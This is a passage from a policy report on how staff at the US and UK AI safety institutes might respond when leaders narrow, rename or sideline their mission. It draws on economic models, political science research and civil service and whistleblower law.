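Suppose she would earn 150 in government and 200 outside, in thousands of dollars. She values the policy she would make herself at 100, an expert newcomer's policy at 60 because the legislature gives newcomers less discretion, and a non-expert newcomer's policy at 20. If half of newcomers are zealots who become experts, staying is worth 150 + 100 = 250 and leaving is worth 200 + (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 20) = 240, so she stays. If nine in ten are such zealots, leaving is worth 200 + (0.9 × 60) + (0.1 ×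 20) = 256, so she leaves because someone else will probably look after the policy.

If the legislature takes away everyone's discretion, policy will be the same whoever holds the job. She would be giving up 50 a year without affecting policy, so she leaves.

Job security affects whether she learns the job. In the example with half zealots, her expertise improves policy by 40 in the first period (60 − 20), and being able to stay is worth another 10 (250 − 240). If the burden of gaining expertise is 45, she will take it on when she is certain to keep her post, since the benefit is 50, but not when she has only a one-in-five chance of keeping it, since the benefit falls to 40 + 2 = 42. A one-year trial period like the one in CAISI's job notice could discourage learning in the same way.

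Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can get expertise only from officials with strong views on policy ("zealots"), because neutral officials have no reason to stay and learn. They also find that a legislature will give an official no discretion if the official's aims are too far from its own. Zealots are therefore most likely to lose the discretion that keeps them in government when they disagree most with their political leaders.

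The result depends on expertise losing at least some of its value outside government. Knowledge of an agency's procedures does, but skill at testing AI models loses much less because companies will pay for it. A climber may therefore learn to test models well so as to sell the skill later. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), who also model slackers and zealots, find that agencies need quite different rules on pay and promotion depending on whether expertise has value in the private sector.

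### Two officials and a narrower mandate

A simpler sum shows who leaves when a minister cuts back the mission. Suppose an official stays if

pay + m × s ≥ outside offer

where m is the value she places on the mission and s is the share of mission work left in her job. The figures are invented, in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Pay | m | Outside offer | Value of staying at s = 1 | Value of staying at s = 0.5 |
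|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 150 | 80 | 200 | 230 | 190 |
| Official B | 150 | 20 | 155 | 170 | 160 |

Both stay while the mission is intact, but if half of it is cut, A leaves and B stays. A leaves once s falls below 0.625 (the pay gap of 50 divided by 80), and B leaves once it falls below 0.25 (5 divided by 20). If the institute employed ten people like each of them, cutting half the mission would lower the average value its staff placed on the mission from 50 to 20, without the minister dismissing anyone or asking what they believed.

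The loss of committed staff in this example depends on A having a better outside offer as well as caring more about the mission. The two tend to go together among people who took the job, because someone with an offer of 200 would have accepted 150 only if she cared about the mission. But an official with the same offer who valued the mission at 120 would stay even at s = 0.5, because 150 + 0.5 × 120 = 210, which is more than 200. So the narrower mandate drives out people who care a lot about the mission, but it may keep a few who care even more.

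A might also wait for a better minister. Staying leaves her 10 worse off in the first year (190 against 200). If the full mission is restored in the second year, she is 30 better off that year than she would have been outside, and if it isn't, she can leave then. Provided she couldn't easily return after leaving, waiting is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of restoration is better than one in three.

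So far the sum includes mission work only while A does it herself. If she also cares about what happens after she goes, it matters who is likely to replace her. Suppose she expects a careless successor and puts the harm at 20. Leaving is then worth 180 and staying 190, so she stays. The officials who stayed in the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War reasoned similarly. If she expects a successor as good as herself, there is no such harm, so leaving is worth 200 and she leaves.

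An outside job that serves the same mission has the opposite effect. If the company offering 200 let her spend 40% of her time on equivalent safety work, its offer would be worth 200 + 32 = 232 to her, and she would leave even if the institute's mission were intact. She might also take a pay cut to leave if the mission were narrowed. A nonprofit that paid 140 but let her work full-time on the mission would be worth 220 to her, which is less than the intact institute (230) but more than the narrowed one (190).

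### Recruits and what they gave up

Some senior staff did come from AI companies, so this reasoning could apply to them. Transformer notes that Paul Christiano, the US institute's head of AI safety, previously led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. Collin Burns, who briefly directed the same institute, had been a researcher at Anthropic. At the UK institute, however, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. Moving between government jobs does not necessarily involve a pay cut, and an intelligence background may suit the institute's newer emphasis on security better than its founding purpose.

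It is harder to say how much the recruits from industry gave up. IFP estimated that the US institute would have to pay senior researchers more than about $195,000 to compete, which suggests that they earn less than they could elsewhere but doesn't show how much less. The right comparison also varies by person. Christiano, for example, had already left OpenAI to run a nonprofit before he joined the institute, so comparing his government salary with what OpenAI would pay overstates what he gave up.

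A pay cut may also be an investment. Someone who earns $50,000 less for two years and then, because of the experience, $30,000 more for five years has given up $100,000 to gain $150,000. Gailmard and Patty allow for this kind of revolving door in their model. Downs would call this person a climber, but during the first two years their pay would look the same as a zealot's.

It is plausible that the institutes' first technical recruits were committed to the mission, but the case rests more on what they could have earned elsewhere than on any record of what they wanted. Evidence about a few senior people is weak evidence about the junior testers who do most of the work, and even weaker about those who joined after the mandates changed.

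### The cause and the institute

Many of the people who care most about AI safety are attached to the cause rather than the institute, and could work on it elsewhere. This makes them less dependent on their minister's approval, but also less useful to an institute that needs defenders. A tester who leaves for a nonprofit may be as committed to AI safety as before, but the institute has lost a tester and the government may no longer hear about her results.

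The cause also differs slightly from the founding purpose. Governments set up the institutes so that the state would have its own knowledge of what advanced models can do. A researcher who moves to an AI company's safety team still serves the cause, since she may reduce the danger from that company's models. But she no longer serves the founding purpose, and her move may leave the government more dependent on what the company tells it. Someone whose main loyalty is to public service would be slower to leave, but quicker to accept the minister's new instructions. An advocate in Downs's sense would stay and fight for the institute, and might give up some of its safety testing to save it.

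Founding staff may still be unusually committed, but this objection weakens the hope that their commitment will protect the institute, because the people most willing to make sacrifices for AI safety are often also the most able to do so elsewhere.

### Who would leave, and when

If founding staff are the most committed, they should be more likely to leave when they lose mission work and discretion than when the institute is renamed, since a new name alone changes neither. An order that stops half the safety tests should drive out people with strong outside offers within months, unless they expect the order to be short-lived or fear who would replace them. Many should go to other safety jobs, some for less money, while people who mainly want to advance their careers should move to product teams whatever the minister does. The institute would then need to pay more to recruit equally good testers,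 or find people who prefer the new mandate.

Concern about the institute's weakness would lead to some of the same departures, but the two explanations imply different behavior when an institute becomes more secure while its mission shrinks, or the reverse. Suppose a government gives an institute a larger budget and permanent legal status but cuts its safety testing. Staff who give in because their institute is fragile should become more willing to resist, whereas people like A should leave. If the institute instead faces closure but keeps its full mission, A should stay until it closes.

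## The view that leaders can get round committed staff

People who hold this view accept that some staff are deeply committed, but argue that this commitment has little effect because leaders control the money, the instructions and who sees the staff's work. Ministers who cut an institute's safety tests may lose the testers who cared most about them, along with skills they wanted for other work. They can avoid this by leaving the testers in their posts and changing what happens to their results.

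### Why leaders want control, and how they get it

In *The Politicized Presidency* (1985), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that Americans hold their president responsible for almost everything the government does, although he can control only a little of it. A president therefore has limited use for neutral competence, the skill of officials who would serve any president equally well. He wants what Moe called responsive competence, skill used for his own aims.

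Presidents can seldom rebuild an agency, so Moe expected them to use the two tools they can change most easily, according to Wikisum's student notes on his chapter. They centralise by moving decisions into the White House, and they politicise by filling senior posts with their own people. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately or without formal models, as *A theory of presidential centralization with politicization* (2025) points out, so they know less about what happens when a leader uses both.

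Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) explains why agencies are often easy to interfere with. American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*) because an agency's opponents help to design it and bargain for rules that will let them obstruct it later. The agency's supporters, who know they may lose the next election, try to write protections into law. The AI institutes' supporters avoided that bargaining by acting through an executive order and a ministerial decision, which was quick but left almost nothing to bind the next government.

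McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), asked how politicians control officials who know more than they do. Watching officials closely and punishing them afterwards takes more effort than setting procedures in advance, such as whom an agency must consult and how long it must wait before acting. A waiting period gives the groups affected time to alert politicians before the agency's decision is final. Suppose an institute had to show each report to the company concerned and to the trade department 30 days before release. A tester could still write what she believed, but the company would have a month to lobby against publication.

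### Means that change what staff do

If a leader removes a task from the institute's mandate, a tester who continues it is disobeying. Adding new tasks can have much the same effect. If twenty testers spend all their time on dangerous capabilities and the minister adds three equally large tasks but no staff, the original task gets only as much time as five testers could give it. Because nobody has ordered a test to stop, staff have no order to protest against.

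Even a determined official who works unpaid evenings can't pay for the computing that a large test needs or hire a chemist to write the questions. Withholding money is less visible than cutting it, because the published budget stays the same while the leader freezes hiring or delays a contract. In the United States, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to hold back money that Congress has appropriated, but it gives a small unit little protection if Congress voted the money to the parent agency as a lump sum.

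A new head can do much of this without any public order, by deciding who works on which model, whose draft goes forward and who gets promoted. When leaders push out a director, as they did with Collin Burns at the US institute, committed testers may also lose the person who argued for their tests in meetings they don't attend. David Lewis's *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008) describes a less visible alternative called layering, in which a president puts appointees above or alongside career managers to take over their decisions. Leaving the top post vacant can also weaken an agency, because an acting head who may be gone in a month is badly placed to fight for a budget.

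### Means that leave the work alone

A leader can stop publication while letting every test continue, as reportedly happened at the US institute in June 2026. Researchers outside government can then no longer check the results or build on them, and a company with a dangerous model avoids public embarrassment. A tester who wants to warn the public has to leak the results, which may be a crime if they are classified.

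The reporting line determines who sees a finding first and who can hold it back. Suppose a tester discovers that a model can plan a serious cyberattack. Under the old arrangement, her finding goes to the agency's director and then to several departments. Under a new one, it goes to a political aide, who can pass it on, ask for more work or do nothing. Her test is the same in both cases, and she may never learn what the aide did. But an interested aide could give her more influence than she had before, so the planned move of the US institute's officials to the White House could either increase or reduce their influence.

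Leaders can also give the decision to another agency. A regulator that could ban a model would notice if it lost that power. Most AI safety institutes have never had that power, and their influence depends on whether others ask for their findings and use them. A leader can end that influence without instructing the institute, by telling the department that makes the decision to rely on the companies' own tests.

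Renaming a body has the least direct effect, because testers can still run the same tests. But people who trusted the body under its old name may wonder whether it still does the same job, and applicants will take the new name as a hint about whom it wants to hire. Over several years, a new name could therefore change who works there, through the kind of sorting by mission that Besley and Ghatak describe.

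### When results stop mattering

An official who cares about preventing harm, more than about testing for its own sake, will count the lost influence as a loss. The earlier sum for whether she stays can include this. Let s be the share of mission work left in her job, as before, and r the share of her findings that reach somebody who acts on them. She stays if

pay + m × s × r ≥ outside offer

The official in the earlier example earns $150,000, values the mission at $80,000 and has an offer of $200,000. If she keeps all her work but half of her findings lose their effect, staying is worth 150 + 80 × 1 × 0.5 = 190, in thousands of dollars. Staying was worth the same when the minister cut half her work, and she leaves because it is less than the 200 she has been offered.

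Getting round her therefore works best if she doesn't notice. The leader may know r, but she has to guess it. If she believes that officials act on two-thirds of her secret findings, she puts the value of staying at about 203 and stays, even if nobody reads them. A leader can also proceed in small steps. Suppose he takes four measures, each of which removes a fifth of the influence that remains:

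| Measures taken | r | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 230 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 214 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 201 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 191 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 183 |

She would leave after the third measure if she kept track of the total loss. But if she treats each measure as a minor loss that doesn't justify resigning, she may still be there after the fourth, when the institute has lost 59% of its influence.

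### Why a new institute is cheaper to redirect

A leader needs fewer people's agreement to redirect a body that has no statute and few long-serving staff.

| Measure | New institute without a statute | Older agency with a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the mandate | A ministerial decision | A vote in the legislature, if the law lists the tasks |
| Replacing the head | The department's choice | Sometimes a confirmation vote or a fixed term of office |
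| Shrinking the staff | Letting short contracts end | More often formal layoffs, with rules on notice and order |
| Stopping reports | An instruction | An instruction, unless the law requires the reports |

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has legal protection that the institutes lack. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress left staffing decisions to FEMA and barred its parent department from substantially reducing its functions. In September 2026 a judge ruled that the department had broken those rules by directing a plan to halve FEMA's staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal judge rules Trump administration plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026). A new institute also has few legislators who depend on its work and would hold a hearing if its funding stopped.

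### Probation and trial periods in the United States

New federal employees usually spend their first year or more on probation or, in some kinds of appointment, on a trial period. They used to keep the job at the end unless the agency acted. Under Executive Order 14284, issued in April 2025, they lose it unless the agency signs a written certificate, which CAISI's job notice mentions. Guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, OPM (2025), gives agencies the last 30 days to decide whether to do so. According to an OPM answer that FEDweek reproduces, employees also lose the job if the agency merely misses the deadline, though it can then ask OPM to reinstate them. A director who wants to remove a stubborn first-year tester can therefore leave the certificate unsigned.

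She would have little chance of overturning this. Since 2 September 2026, under OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026), such appeals go to OPM itself. They used to go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate body that works much like a court. OPM's questions and answers on the rule list the permitted grounds:

- discrimination for partisan political reasons
- discrimination because of marital status
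- a failure to follow the required steps when the dismissal concerns something from before the person was hired

The employee has to prove her case and can't demand documents from the agency. A tester who lost her job for defending a biological test would struggle to call this partisan discrimination, since people in both parties support such tests. She might not be able to appeal at all. The rule covers most first-year staff hired through the standard open process (the competitive service), but among those hired outside it (the excepted service), it covers only veterans hired under a special authority. She could still complain of whistleblower retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal watchdog.

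Courts may give dismissed staff only part of what they want. In September 2025 a judge ruled that the mass firing of probationary employees earlier that year was unlawful and ordered agencies to correct their records, according to AFGE, a union that brought the case. But the Supreme Court had already blocked an order to reinstate more than 16,000 of these employees, according to SCOTUSblog. The government appealed the September ruling, and the appeal judges heard the case in August 2026.

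### Schedule F and its successor

Federal employees who have served long enough gain a right to notice and appeal before dismissal, though this doesn't stop a fixed-term appointment from expiring. In 2020, President Trump created an exception, called Schedule F, for career staff in posts that influence policy. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump restored it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026). Agencies must still hire for these posts on merit, but they can dismiss staff without the usual procedures, and those staff can't appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

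The government's stated reasons include quiet resistance by staff. In its January 2025 order, the White House (2025) complained of career employees "resisting and undermining" their leaders' policies. In the abstract of its final rule, OPM (2026) refers to staff who obstruct democracy by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives". The rule still forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but OPM has left enforcement to the employing agency, which may be the one accused of retaliating.

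The category took practical effect on 3 June 2026, when Trump signed an order moving 8,000 employees into it. About 97% of the posts were at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal scale, or above, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* that the employees' status changed on the day of the order. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) lists a few kinds of post at NIST, all for policy advisers. It doesn't name their offices, so it is unclear whether any of them work at the US institute.

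The category therefore puts an institute's senior advisers at more risk than its testers, who for now are more vulnerable to trial periods and expiring contracts. That could change, because agency heads can propose adding posts. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier instructions extended the definition to people "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals. However, an official quoted by FEDagent said there were no plans to add more job titles.

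The law remains unsettled. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, argues that Congress meant the exception only for political appointees. The administration has separately claimed that Article II of the Constitution lets the president fire employees regardless of civil service law. A full federal appeals court agreed in June to consider the question (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). A New York judge rejected the claim in October (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*), and another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge proceed in December (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). If the administration finally won, long-serving officials in old agencies could become nearly as easy to fire as a tester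 in a trial period, and it would matter less that an institute is new.

### Fixed-term civil servants in Britain

British law counts the end of a fixed-term contract as a dismissal. But under the Employment Rights Act 1996, employees, including civil servants, have generally needed two years' service before they can claim that a dismissal was unfair. Someone dismissed for her political opinions is an exception and can claim from her first day. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to cut the two-year requirement to six months in January 2027. A tester who took a 12-month post at the UK institute in 2024 could not have brought an ordinary claim when it ended. A colleague who completed 24 months could have, but would probably have lost if the department showed that it had hired her for a limited project.

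Regulations from 2002 also stop employers treating fixed-term staff worse than comparable permanent staff without good reason. They usually make a job permanent after four years of successive contracts, but the UK institute is only three years old.

British ministers have less say than American leaders over who holds a particular post. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 generally requires the civil service to recruit on merit through open competition, and senior officials manage the staff. A minister who wanted to redirect the institute would therefore rely more on changing its mandate or budget and letting contracts expire than on appointing loyal staff.

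### The price of driving out expertise

Critics of this view reply that leaders who keep bypassing the experts they need will lose them. In *Politicization and Expertise* (2019), the political scientist Mark Richardson used a survey of American federal executives and found that civil servants who disagreed with their political appointees about policy were more likely to see their agency as politicised. Those who saw it that way were more likely to leave and did less to build up their expertise. This fits Gailmard and Patty's model, in which officials develop expertise only if they expect enough discretion to use it.

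It's unclear from the survey how much damage politicisation does, because unhappy executives may be quicker both to call their agency politicised and to leave it, which would produce the same pattern. Executives also deal with appointees directly, while a junior tester may hardly notice them until they cancel something she cares about.

Lewis's 2008 book also found that federal programmes run by political appointees got lower marks in the government's own assessments than those run by career managers. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency*, adds that presidents often hand out posts to reward supporters, and that politicisation can leave them with less control over the bureaucracy. An appointee who doesn't understand a test, for example, can't tell whether the staff ran it properly. Leaders may also be able to have both skill and responsiveness. Wolf, in *Neutral and Responsive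 Competence*, re-examined the Bureau of the Budget from 1939 to 1948 and concluded that it was responsive to Presidents Roosevelt and Truman while remaining neutrally competent.

How far this reply applies to an AI institute depends on what its leader wants. A leader who wants no tests loses nothing when the testers leave. Another may want to know how good Chinese models are but would rather not publish warnings about American ones. Many of the same people do both jobs, so he has a reason to treat them well and to prefer measures they won't notice. He may also be willing to lose their expertise, since the loss can take years and he may have left office by then. He has less time at a small institute, where two resignations could halve a team of four who are the only people able to run a particular biological test.

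### Busy staff and unread findings

If leaders get round their staff, the staff may stay committed while the institute's influence falls. Testers would keep running demanding tests and would describe their purpose much as they did in 2023, so someone who interviewed only the staff would think the institute was doing well. But departments would ask for their findings less often, companies would fix fewer of the problems testers found, and ministers would announce decisions before the relevant tests had finished.

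Committed staff would also leave later than if they resigned as soon as they lost mission work. Few would leave in the weeks after an order that kept the tests going, but several might leave together a year or two later, after learning that nobody had used their results. If a government repeatedly delayed or changed a decision because of a finding its leaders disliked, that would be good evidence against this view, especially if those leaders had already replaced the institute's head and stopped its public reports.

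## The view that officials owe obedience to the government of the day

A tester who gives up safety work because her minister tells her to may think that a public servant ought to do what an elected government lawfully asks, even if she preferred what the last one asked. Dropping the old purpose would then be a sign of professional duty, and people who hold this view think she would be right to do it. On each of the views so far, she looks like a disappointment, either because she was too weak to resist, because she never cared enough, or because a clever leader outmanoeuvred her.

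### The official's honour

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that politicians should take sides, fight and answer personally for the results, while officials should administer impartially. An official who thinks an order is wrong should say so, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". Weber believed the whole machinery of the state would fall apart without this self-denial.

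Weber knew that officials could often get their way if they tried. He observed that in routine business the trained head of a division had more power than the minister, who knew less about the work. An official who used that advantage for her own cause would be making policy without having to answer for it, and Weber thought Germany had suffered badly from having officials in posts that needed politicians.

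Officials can obey the government of the day and still exercise moral judgement. In *Office as a Vocation*, Du Gay objects to the common assumption that a subordinate cannot be a moral agent. An official who carries out a policy she voted against may have thought hard and concluded that her office requires her to do so.

British civil servants have this duty in their contracts. Under *The Civil Service code* (UK Government, 2015), they must serve the government whatever its politics, and they must not frustrate a decision once ministers have taken it, even by doing nothing. A civil servant with a concern can raise it with her managers and then with the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator. If that doesn't resolve it and she still can't carry out the instruction, she has to resign.

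Robert Armstrong, the head of the civil service, put the point more bluntly in a 1985 memorandum, written after a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defence official who had leaked papers about the sinking of an Argentine warship. In the revised version, reprinted in Hansard (1987), Armstrong denied that the civil service had any "constitutional personality" separate from the government of the day. He wrote that officials should carry out decisions they dislike "with precisely the same energy and good will" as any others. An official who faced a fundamental issue of conscience could appeal to the top of the service, but then had to obey or leave.

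The American ideal is neutral competence, which Moe thought was of only limited use to presidents. A column in Government Executive (2023) describes a career executive as "duty-bound" to help make an appointee's decision work, though both should keep gathering data and reconsider if necessary. American officials also swear an oath to the Constitution, and Congress writes many of their duties into law, so a president's instruction doesn't always settle what they should do.

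### From elections to obedience

The argument for obedience has four steps:

1. Voters choose political leaders and can remove them.
2. Those leaders may set a public body's priorities, within the law.
3. Officials have no mandate of their own, because nobody elected them.
4. Officials may therefore advise against a change, but once leaders have decided, they must carry it out or resign.

The AI institutes' founding purpose also came from elected leaders, as its defenders can point out, but voters in both countries replaced those leaders in 2024, and neither government had put the purpose into statute. An official who keeps to that purpose against her current minister's wishes is siding with an earlier elected government against the present one.

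The missing statute matters morally as well as practically. In a lecture that the newsletter ukcivilservant published as *Could the Civil Service Restrain a Populist, Anti-Democratic Government?*, the public lawyer Ben Yong argued that officials borrow their legitimacy from ministers, from Parliament when they enforce a statute, and from the courts when they uphold the law. A FEMA employee who resists an unlawful staff cut can say that she is obeying Congress. On this view, a tester at either AI institute can appeal to little except her leaders' current instructions, because no statute covers her work.

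The law sets a limit, which a British court considered in 2024. The government had told officials to carry out a minister's decision to deport someone to Rwanda even if the European Court of Human Rights had asked Britain to wait. The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, argued that this would make its members break the code. Chamberlain (2024), in *FDA, R (on the application of) v Minister for the Cabinet Office*, ruled against the union. He held that officials must refuse instructions that are clearly contrary to domestic law, but that no such rule covers international law. The union itself had said in its *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2024) that it did not expect civil servants to refuse a minister's instruction. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park isn't even a treaty, so it would give a tester no legal reason to refuse a narrower mandate.

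### A new name, a withheld result and a false one

The argument works well for a lawful change of name. A member of the UK institute's staff who heard in early 2025 that "safety" would become "security" could have warned that foreign partners might read the change as a retreat. After the decision, she should use the new name. She should also accept a narrower mandate that comes with it, since whether to test for loss of control or for fraud is a question of priorities. The minister's preferences have more electoral support than hers, even though few voters had the institute in mind when they voted.

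An order not to publish a true finding is a harder case. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon in 30 out of 100 trials, and her leaders tell her to keep the result inside government. In June 2026, American officials reportedly told the US institute's staff to do this with its reports. Under Armstrong's memorandum, ministers decide what information to release and when. There can also be good reasons for secrecy, because a public report might show attackers which model to use before the company has fixed it.

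The argument for obedience depends on voters being able to judge their leaders, and they can't judge how a government handled a danger they never heard about. Leaders who withhold a finding to avoid embarrassment weaken the accountability that gives them their claim to obedience. The duties of a tester at an institute also depend on what the government says in public. If a minister stays silent about a finding, she can keep it confidential. If he wants to tell Parliament, falsely, that tests found nothing serious, she can't help draft the statement, because the Civil Service Code forbids her to mislead Parliament knowingly. She can insist that he sees the result, object in writing, and resign, but she still can't tell the public, because her duty of confidence continues after she leaves.

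If a model helped in 30 trials, the argument for obedience doesn't cover an order to report 3. Elections give leaders authority to decide what to do about the result, but they don't change what happened in the trials. British officials must set out facts truthfully and must not ignore inconvenient ones. Weber's position is less clear because he made no explicit exception for orders to falsify. But he also wrote that the state's technical work depends on officials' integrity, and a testing institute can't do that work if it invents results.

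Leaders rarely need to ask for a false number, because they can ask for a summary that calls the risk "limited", or tell staff to test models only with their safeguards switched on. They have the authority to choose the tests, but presenting the results as an answer to a question the tests didn't cover is deceptive. A tester who cares about the mission may do more good by insisting on one accurate sentence about the method than by fighting over which tests to run.

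### Where the rules draw the line

American rules on scientific integrity treat altering results differently from withholding a whole report. The federal research misconduct policy of 2000 defines falsification to include changing or leaving out results so that the research record is inaccurate. Changing a 30 to a 3 is therefore misconduct, but withholding a complete and accurate report generally isn't, though other agency rules may protect scientists' freedom to publish. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to have a senior political appointee direct the process for judging alleged violations, so a tester who was told to break the rules might have to complain to a colleague of the person who gave that instruction.

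Whistleblower law protects some officials who go further. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, a federal employee may disclose what she reasonably believes is evidence of any of the following:

- a violation of law
- gross mismanagement or gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

Congress added the censorship of research in 2012, but only where the censorship itself involves one of these wrongs. Disagreement with a lawful policy is not enough. The tester with the biological result might have a good case that the danger is substantial and specific. But if the result is classified, the Act protects her only if she takes it to an authorised recipient such as an inspector general, and not if she gives it to a journalist. Since developers' agreements with the US institute allow classified testing, this could apply to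 the most alarming findings. Companies' trade secrets may cause a similar problem.

Federal employees are also protected when they refuse an order that would require them to break the law. *Civil Servant Suits*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, calls the right to resist unlawful orders "rarely exercised and little understood" and proposes letting officials sue over such orders. Immigration agents brought such a suit when the Obama administration told them not to deport certain young immigrants, but an appeals court held that they had no standing.

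In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reveal crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety or attempts to cover them up. Workers qualify more easily if they tell their employer or a regulator than if they tell the press, and they lose the protection if the disclosure is a crime, for instance under the Official Secrets Act. In both countries, therefore, an official who refuses to falsify a result has much stronger legal support than one who publishes a true result against orders, and the law offers almost no protection to an official who only wants the old mandate restored.

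### Duties beyond the minister

In *The Machinery of Government*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2020) disputes the claim that officials have no authority of their own. According to Verret-Hamelin (2021), in *La vocation libérale du bureaucrate*, Heath thinks the civil service is legitimate so long as it upholds three liberal principles: efficiency (changes that benefit some people and harm nobody), equality before the law, and individual liberty. Permanent officials also make government more consistent and far-sighted than politicians would alone. The civil service can therefore, in some circumstances, check an elected government's excesses.

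Heath's efficiency principle, which justifies state intervention where markets fail, fits AI testing quite well, since it is a clear market failure when a company profits from a dangerous model while strangers bear the risk. But the principle also covers fraud and cyberattacks, which harm strangers too. A tester whose minister moved her from testing for loss of control to testing for fraud could not easily claim that he had abandoned Heath's principles. Heath also based his account on permanent officials in countries with a British-style system, and a researcher on a two-year contract provides little of the continuity he values.

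Critics doubt that officials' idea of the public interest deserves this much trust. Alexander Schaefer, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, argues that even well-meaning experts reflect a narrow range of experience, and that expertise works best when others can see and contest it. An institute that recruits heavily from a few AI companies and the safety movement is open to this criticism. But the same argument counts against secret testing, because outside experts can't challenge a result they haven't seen.

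Rosemary O'Leary's *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006) is about quiet resistance by officials, which she calls guerrilla government. Her cases include federal employees in Nevada who worked with environmental groups and journalists to get water for dying wetlands. O'Leary doesn't assume that such officials are right, and she advises managers to listen to dissenters before they start acting in secret.

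Legal scholar Jennifer Nou has studied both hidden and open resistance. Legal History Blog's *A History of Bureaucratic Resistance* (2016) describes her catalogue of the tactics that civil servants have used against superiors, in good faith and bad. Nou, in *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019), considers only open defiance by officials acting in their official roles. Michael Herz, in a review for Jotwell, lists the conditions she sets for it:

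- The leaders have stopped listening to expert staff, so that information no longer travels up as well as orders down.
- The official has tried every internal route that stood a chance.
- She keeps to matters she has expertise in and to the norms of her profession.
- She accepts the legal consequences.
- The order clearly violates legality, scientific integrity or morality.

Renaming an institute does not meet the last condition. An order to falsify a result does, and a tester who also met the other conditions could openly refuse it. A publication ban might meet it if leaders were hiding an urgent danger, but a delay while a company fixed the problem would not. Nou thinks the conditions usually make disobedience hard to justify. Herz adds that Nou considers only how clear the violation is, and that its importance should count too.

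Quiet resistance doesn't meet Nou's conditions, because nobody can hold an official responsible for defiance that is kept secret. It also works poorly as a general rule. If the testers of 2023 had thought the fear of catastrophe was overblown and had secretly slowed the safety tests their ministers wanted, most supporters of the institutes would have called it sabotage. Those supporters can defend secret resistance by today's testers only by claiming that today's testers are right about the risk, which an elected government may dispute. So when a government lawfully changes the mandate, the case for arguing openly and then obeying is stronger.

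### What silence means under this norm

Committed staff who accept this duty will argue hard inside the institute before a decision and comply afterwards, so outsiders will find little evidence of their commitment. A tester may lose a promotion for telling her director that dropping a biological test is a mistake. She has then made a sacrifice for the mission and meets the definition of commitment used here, even if she stops the test the next morning.

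The norm therefore makes silence much weaker evidence of indifference. Suppose half of an institute's staff are committed, and uncommitted staff never object in public. If 40% of committed staff would object publicly to a narrower mandate, someone who stays silent has a 37.5% chance of being committed (0.30 out of 0.80). If a strong norm cuts the 40% to 5%, that chance rises to about 49% (0.475 out of 0.975), almost the same as the 50% for staff as a whole. These figures are invented, but any large drop in public objections would have a similar effect.

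Staff who comply out of duty should still give different advice from staff who comply out of indifference. An official who follows Weber or Armstrong owes her minister her honest opinion, so until he decides, she keeps telling him about a risk he doesn't want to hear about. An indifferent official leaves it out. Yong warned that civil servants often try too hard to please a new government, and that after enough hints they may drop unwelcome considerations from their advice. An official who does so has failed in her duty as this view defines it, although the public would see the same compliance in both cases. Internal papers could reveal the difference, as could interviews and surveys like those researchers have carried out in older agencies.

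The norm also makes it harder to compare the American and British institutes. British staff have an explicit duty to carry out decisions or resign, and they need ministers' authorisation to talk to the media. They might therefore object in public less often than American staff even if they care just as much about the mission. But many testers in both countries came from companies and universities, where researchers expect to publish and argue openly. If the norm takes years to learn, recent recruits should be more willing to speak out than colleagues who have spent their careers in government, regardless of which group cares more about the mission.

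## What officials in established agencies did when leaders opposed their mission

Researchers have interviewed officials in older agencies and followed their careers over many years to learn whether those who stay silent do so out of duty, fear or indifference. Most of this research concerns the American federal government, where a new president can put an agency under leaders who dislike its purpose. Officials there have mostly complied, often after arguing first. Some senior officials have left, and there is little evidence of sabotage.

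### Arguing, then complying

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, promising to cut regulation and control the bureaucracy. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, studied his presidency because she expected it to provoke more resistance than any other. She picked four agencies whose policies he wanted to change substantially: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Food and Nutrition Service, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1990 and 1991 she interviewed 70 current and former career officials from these agencies. About three-quarters of them had reached the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the career civil service.

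Golden sorted officials' responses into exit, voice, loyalty and neglect. Her "voice" includes leaks and sabotage as well as open argument, so it covers what this report separates into voice and quiet resistance. Loyalty and neglect are two kinds of compliance. Loyal officials carried out a policy because they agreed with it or thought it their duty. Those she classed under neglect went along because they were afraid or had no strong views.

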